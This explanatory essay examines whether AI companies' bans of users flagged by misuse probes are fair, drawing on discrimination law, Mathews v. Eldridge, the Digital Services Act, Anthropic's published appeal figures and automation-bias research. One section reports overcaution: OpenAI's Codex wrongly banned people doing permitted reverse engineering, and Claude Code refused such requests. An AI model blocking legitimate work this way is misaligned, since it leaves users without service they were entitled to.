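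Discrimination law can apply even where none of these rules do, because it usually doesn't matter whether a person or a machine treated someone unfairly. Colorado's new law expressly rules out the use of an automated system as a defence to discrimination claims about the decisions it covers. In the EU, the Racial Equality Directive of 2000 covers services offered to the public. It prohibits neutral rules that put an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, unless they are an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. A probe that wrongly flags a dialect associated with an ethnic group could fall under this prohibition. Preventing cyberattacks is a legitimate aim, so the case would probably depend on necessity. When Kim and colleagues trained their own text filters, making dialect examples 1% of the training data nearly closed the gap in false flags. A company that had not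 tried such a simple remedy would find it hard to argue that its probe's errors were necessary. American law is less uniform, and some statutes require proof that the company intended to discriminate, which unequal error rates alone rarely provide.

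## Notice, human review and appeal

A ban can be unfair even where the laws on automated decisions don't apply. Lawyers and philosophers have a broader idea of procedural fairness, which concerns how a decision-maker treats a person before and after a harmful decision. A fair procedure is a banned user's main way to present facts that no probe could have found in the conversation, such as a client's permission for a penetration test.

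### The parts of a fair procedure

A person facing a harmful decision needs notice of it, reasons specific enough to respond to, a chance to give their side, and an impartial decision-maker who is free to change the result. If the decision was wrong, they also need a remedy.

If notice, human review or appeal fails, the other two can become useless. Suppose a company bans a penetration tester for "cyber abuse" after 300 conversations about security. The company notifies the tester but doesn't identify the conversation that led to the ban, so the tester doesn't know which client's contract to send with an appeal. Even a careful reviewer would then have only the text that led to the ban.

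It is difficult for staff to judge their own company's system impartially, but the company can at least give each appeal to someone who took no part in the ban and gains nothing by upholding it. Reopening the account is not a full remedy, because mistaken flags left on record may count towards another ban, and the user may have lost prepaid credit or a client during the ban.

### The Mathews test

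American courts use a test from the Supreme Court case *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much procedure a government owes someone. George Eldridge received disability benefits until a state agency concluded from a questionnaire and medical reports that he was no longer disabled. The agency sent him its reasons and let him reply in writing before the payments stopped. He could get a hearing only afterwards, and people in his position typically waited more than a year for a final decision.

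The Court considered how much the person stood to lose, how likely the existing procedure was to produce a mistake, how much another safeguard would help, and what it would cost the government. It decided Eldridge had no right to a hearing before his benefits stopped. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), it had required a prior hearing for people on welfare, who might have nothing to live on while they waited. Disability benefits did not depend on financial need, and the Court thought written medical reports were usually reliable enough.

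In a 1997 case about parking tickets in Chicago, Judge Richard Posner treated the test almost literally as a comparison of costs and benefits. On that reading, a safeguard is worthwhile if

reduction in the chance of a wrongful decision × harm from a wrongful decision > cost of the safeguard

Suppose half an hour of human review costs $25 and a wrongful ban costs the user $500. Reviewing every ban is then worthwhile if it prevents a wrongful ban in more than 5% of cases. If a wrongful refusal costs the user 50 cents, reviewing refusals isn't worthwhile even if every review finds a mistake.

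The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw objected in 1976 that the test leaves out the dignity of the person affected. People can reasonably want someone to hear them even if the result would be the same. A banned user gets this from a person's considered answer, but not from an automatic confirmation of the ban.

The Constitution's due process clauses bind governments, not private companies. In *Prager University v. Google* (2020), a free speech case, a federal appeals court held that YouTube did not become a government actor by opening its site to the public, and the same distinction applies to due process. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI can therefore ban American users without passing the Mathews test, unless the government compels the ban or acts through the company. But if a state agency stopped someone's benefits because of a company's probe reading, the agency would have to pass the test.

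### Three failures by governments

Governments have used automated scores and calculations without adequate safeguards, even where the law required a fair procedure. From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to detect benefit fraud. MiDAS spread a person's quarterly pay evenly across the weeks of the quarter, so someone who worked for one month and then claimed benefits could appear to have hidden earnings. It sent suspects a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer checked, and failing to answer within ten days could lead to a finding of fraud. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefits.

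The agency later reviewed these decisions and found that 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings made by the computer alone were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 made with some staff involvement. The staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so the lower figure doesn't measure how many mistakes they corrected. But their involvement did not make the findings reliable. Many people also were not effectively notified, so they had no real chance to answer.

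Houston's school district used scores based on pupils' test results when deciding which teachers to dismiss. The software company SAS calculated the scores and kept its method secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could check them. The district also acknowledged that correcting one teacher's score would require a new analysis that could change everyone else's.

In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial because they had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores. The district settled, paying $237,000 in legal fees and agreeing not to dismiss teachers over scores that nobody could verify. The teachers knew their scores but could not check how they were calculated. A banned user would be in the same position if the company had not kept the record needed to reconstruct a flag.

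Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged people's income much as MiDAS did and told welfare recipients to show that they did not owe the resulting debts. In 2021 a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had given notice, but it put the burden of proof on people who often no longer had their old payslips. A company does something similar if it bans a user because of a probe reading and restores the account only if the user proves their innocence.

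### Whether companies should meet similar standards

The argument for holding large companies to similar standards is that their users can be just as dependent on them and have just as little power to negotiate. A programmer may build a business around one company's model, accept terms that only the company can change, and lose access overnight. Under the Santa Clara Principles, which civil society groups and academics published in 2018, internet platforms should publish the number of accounts they suspend, notify the people affected, and let them appeal to someone who was not involved in the decision.

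Companies can reply that they need to be free to stop serving people they consider dangerous, and that customers can choose a competitor. The second point is weaker for the most capable models, because few companies offer them.

Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman give a more practical reply in *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024). They argue that people can't usefully review every disputed decision on a large platform. YouTube removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments in three months, and overworked reviewers would tend to approve whatever the software had done. Griffin and Stallman would rather have a smaller number of well-trained experts study representative samples and use their findings to improve the system.

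For probes, studying samples is the better way to find errors that many users share, such as a higher false positive rate for a dialect. It doesn't help the tester whose innocence depends on one contract. Griffin and Stallman would allow for such cases by letting anyone who loses all access to a platform appeal to a human reviewer, perhaps with exceptions for spam and duplicate accounts. The practical objection therefore applies mainly to refusals and other small interventions, and much less to bans on established users.

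### The Digital Services Act

The EU has written several of these safeguards into the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), usually shortened to DSA. Husovec (2024), in *Fair Moderation Process*, describes it as "due process regulation for companies". The duties depend on the kind of service:

| Article | Who must comply | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | Hosting services, which store information at a user's request | Reasons for a restriction |
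| 20 | Online platforms, which also make that information available to the public | A free internal complaint for at least six months |
| 21 | Online platforms | Access to an independent dispute body |

Article 17 applies when a company restricts content, payments, the service or an account because something the user provided was illegal or broke its terms. According to the text in Prighter's *Statement of reasons*, the company must give the facts it relied on, the rule the user broke and the ways to challenge the decision. It must also disclose any use of automated means to detect the content or make the decision. The reasons have to be specific enough for the user to challenge the decision effectively, so the tester in the earlier example could object that "cyber abuse" was too vague.

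Husovec points out that the article does not prohibit a company from generating the reasons automatically. He also considers the article's list of restrictions exhaustive. Refusing to answer a prompt doesn't obviously fit the list, because the user's own text remains as visible as before. Routing the user to a weaker model fits better, since the list includes suspending part of a service, and Husovec counts slowing a service down as a restriction.

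Under Article 20, the company must reverse its decision if the complaint shows that the user did nothing to deserve it. As worded in Prighter's *Internal complaint-handling system*, the article requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints and forbids making them "solely on the basis of automated means". Griffin and Stallman argue that people may supervise the complaint system as a whole without reading each complaint. If they are right, Article 20 does not guarantee that a person will read a banned user's conversation.

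A user who loses the complaint can go to a certified dispute body under Article 21. This costs the user little or nothing, and the body normally has 90 days to decide, but its decision doesn't bind either side. The user can also go to court.

These rights may not cover an ordinary chatbot conversation. A company could argue that a private conversation is not on an online platform because nobody makes it available to the public. In EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* (2022), the definition of "dissemination to the public" requires a potentially unlimited audience. A conversation shared through a public link fits that definition better.

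Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) states that the DSA covers only "some aspects" of Claude.ai, but its overview does not list them. For the services it considers covered, Anthropic mentions blocking web addresses in search, handling users' reports and acting against accounts. It describes its classifiers as prompted or fine-tuned Claude models and does not mention probes.

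Anthropic's help page *Report, block, and remove content from Claude* explains how to report shared conversations and how site owners can keep their pages out of Claude's web search. Anthropic also reserves the right there to suspend people who frequently provide "manifestly illegal content", after a warning. That wording closely follows Article 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which applies only to online platforms, so Anthropic may regard its sharing feature as an online platform.

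Some lawyers would include more. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that ChatGPT is a hosting service because it stores users' prompts and the custom chatbots they build, and that the custom chatbots also make it partly a platform. They acknowledge that scholars disagree on whether search engines are hosting services.

In August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA). The designation requires OpenAI to assess risks and undergo audits from January 2027, but it doesn't make ChatGPT an online platform, so it gives banned users no new right to complain under Article 20. Whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately remains open, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026).

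Anthropic's *Designated point of contact for users in the EU* reports that in the six months to October 2025, the company had "well below" the 45 million EU users needed for such a designation. Articles 17, 20 and 21 don't depend on that threshold. It is less clear whether they apply when Anthropic closes an account because of a private conversation. A lawyer could argue that Article 20 applies because the ban also stops the user from sharing conversations. Anthropic could reply that the text that led to the ban was never public.

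### Anthropic's bans and appeals

Anthropic (2026) publishes its ban and appeal figures every half-year. Together with the two previous editions, Anthropic (2026) and Anthropic (2025), they show a sharp rise:

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals | Overturned, as a share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
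| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

The 10.6% is the share of appeals that succeeded, not the share of bans that were wrong, and there were only about 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans. A paying customer with years of work in an account has much more reason to appeal than someone who runs hundreds of fake accounts. But some wrongly banned users won't appeal, and reviewers will wrongly reject some of those who do.

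The same figures are therefore consistent with very different error rates. Suppose that every overturned ban was a mistake. If every wrongly banned user appealed and won, 42,000 bans (0.37%) were wrong. If only one wrongly banned user in ten appealed, and reviewers overturned half of those bans, 840,000 bans (7.4%) were wrong.

The Supreme Court had the same difficulty in Mathews. The two sides put the reversal rate for disability decisions anywhere from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on which cases they counted. The Court said that "bare statistics" rarely measure the fairness of a procedure well.

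The rise in successful appeals from 3.3% to 10.6% is also ambiguous. Bans increased almost eightfold, so Anthropic may have started banning people on weaker evidence. Its reviewers may also have become more willing to admit mistakes, or the reasons for bans may have changed. Some decisions may concern appeals from the previous period, since Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* says replies are taking longer than usual.

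The totals also include bans for unsupported locations and breaches of the terms of service. Evidence that a user is in an unsupported location is unrelated to the content of their conversations. Suppose that 95% of bans were for location and 1% of those were wrong, while the other 5% were for misuse and 20% of those were wrong. The overall error rate would be about 2%, from which a user banned for misuse could learn almost nothing about the evidence against them. To make the figures informative, the company would have to publish appeals and audit results for each reason, and separately for bans that began with a probe reading.

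Anthropic's appeal form requires users to log in with the banned account. They can generally export their data there too, which could help them find the conversation at issue, but Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation. Anthropic does not explain how its staff review appeals or whether they see the original score.

### The bans on Codex users

In autumn 2026, OpenAI banned or restricted several people who had used its programming tool Codex for reverse engineering (taking a product apart to work out how it functions). Koebler (2026) reported in *Reverse Engineer Anything*, published by 404 Media, that owners were using AI to repair abandoned devices and remove surveillance advertising from their televisions. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code also had requests refused, but VPNLab (2026), in *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering*, found reports of bans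 only at OpenAI.

One of those users, log4j, had been studying a Samsung television. On 23 October log4j reported being banned for "cyber abuse" and losing about $500 in the account. Three days later Tarun Gogineni, an engineer at OpenAI, wrote that the blocks were "mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries" and that OpenAI did not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex. On 3 November log4j posted an email in which OpenAI apologised and said it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), reproduced the email.

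OpenAI has not identified the system behind these bans. Every classifier has a decision boundary, so Gogineni's remark doesn't show whether the company used a probe, a text classifier or another method.

The notice named a category of misuse, and log4j, who had published the work on the television two days earlier, could guess what had caused the ban. Someone with many projects might have had no idea. OpenAI asks people who appeal to describe the relevant account activity and explain why the closure was a mistake, which is hard to do without knowing which activity it objects to. Prominent programmers had also criticised the blocks, and that attention may have helped log4j, but an unknown user can't count on it. By 10 November, OpenAI had not disclosed how many accounts the blocks had affected.

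If Gogineni described the policy correctly, a reviewer didn't need any evidence from the user to see that reverse engineering alone was no reason for a ban. A person who knew the rule and read the conversation before the ban was issued could probably have prevented the mistake.

### Whether reviewers correct scores

Adding a reviewer helps only if the reviewer sometimes disagrees with the system for good reasons. Automation bias is people's tendency to rely on a computer's output even when they have better evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured it in 1999 with students who monitored gauges in a simulated flight. Students with a computer aid responded correctly to 59% of the events it failed to report, while students without an aid responded correctly to 97% of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about two-thirds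 of the time.

Experts also defer to automated suggestions. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists chose the right category for 82% of images when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

More encouraging evidence comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had produced some incorrect risk scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong. They did not know about the fault, but they had details of the call and the family's records, which may have made a wrong score look implausible.

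Overriding a score doesn't always make a decision fairer. Alex Albright (2019) found that Kentucky judges overrode lenient bail recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores.

None of these studies tested people who review probe readings, so their percentages don't apply here. But the hotline study suggests that access to independent information helps, and misuse reviewers often have little of it. They also rarely find out what the user went on to do, so they can't easily learn from their mistakes. If a company shows them a reading of 0.93 and a highlighted passage, they are even more likely to defer to the probe.

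### A review that tests the flag

One remedy is to hide the probe score until the reviewer has made an initial decision. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that people followed wrong AI advice less often when the design made them think first, for example by having them decide before they saw the advice. Participants tended to dislike the designs that helped most, so a company can't judge a review procedure by how much its staff like it.

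When a user is suspected of misuse, the reviewer would first read the whole conversation, including the source of any pasted text, without seeing the probe reading or any highlighted passages. The review queue would include some unflagged conversations, so that a case's presence there doesn't reveal that it was flagged. The reviewer would then record any rule the user broke, the words that show it, and any possible innocent explanation.

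The reviewer would see the reading only then, along with the probe's error rates for that kind of text and that version of the model. If the reading changes the reviewer's mind, the reviewer should have to write down why. "The score was high" would not be enough, because the score is what the review is supposed to test. A colleague could check a reason such as "I overlooked the request for stolen passwords" against the conversation.

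Before a permanent ban, the user should get the relevant messages and a chance to explain them. In an emergency, the provider can suspend the account first and hear the user afterward, much as the Supreme Court allowed disability benefits to stop before a hearing in Mathews v. Eldridge. On appeal, a second reviewer would read the user's explanation before seeing the first reviewer's conclusion. This reviewer also needs the authority to restore the account, remove the flags and refund lost credit.

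A large company could afford to have a person review every appeal. Anthropic received about 2,200 appeals a day in the first half of 2026. At half an hour each, reviewing them would take about 140 people working eight hours a day. The company could start with appeals against bans for misuse, since a dispute about a user's location needs a different kind of check.

The company also has to check bans that nobody appealed. It could draw 1,000 of them at random and give them the same review. If reviewers found 50 mistakes, the estimated error rate would be 5%, give or take about 1.4 percentage points. If they found none, the company could be 95% confident that the rate was below about 0.3%, provided that its reviewers can recognise mistakes.

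To test whether reviewers can recognise wrongful bans, the company could add conversations to the audit whose background it has confirmed independently, such as authorised penetration tests that a client has vouched for. Reviewers would see the evidence that a real user could supply, but not the company's confirmation. If they upheld bans in 30% of these cases, the company would know that its audit was missing many wrongful bans of the same kind.
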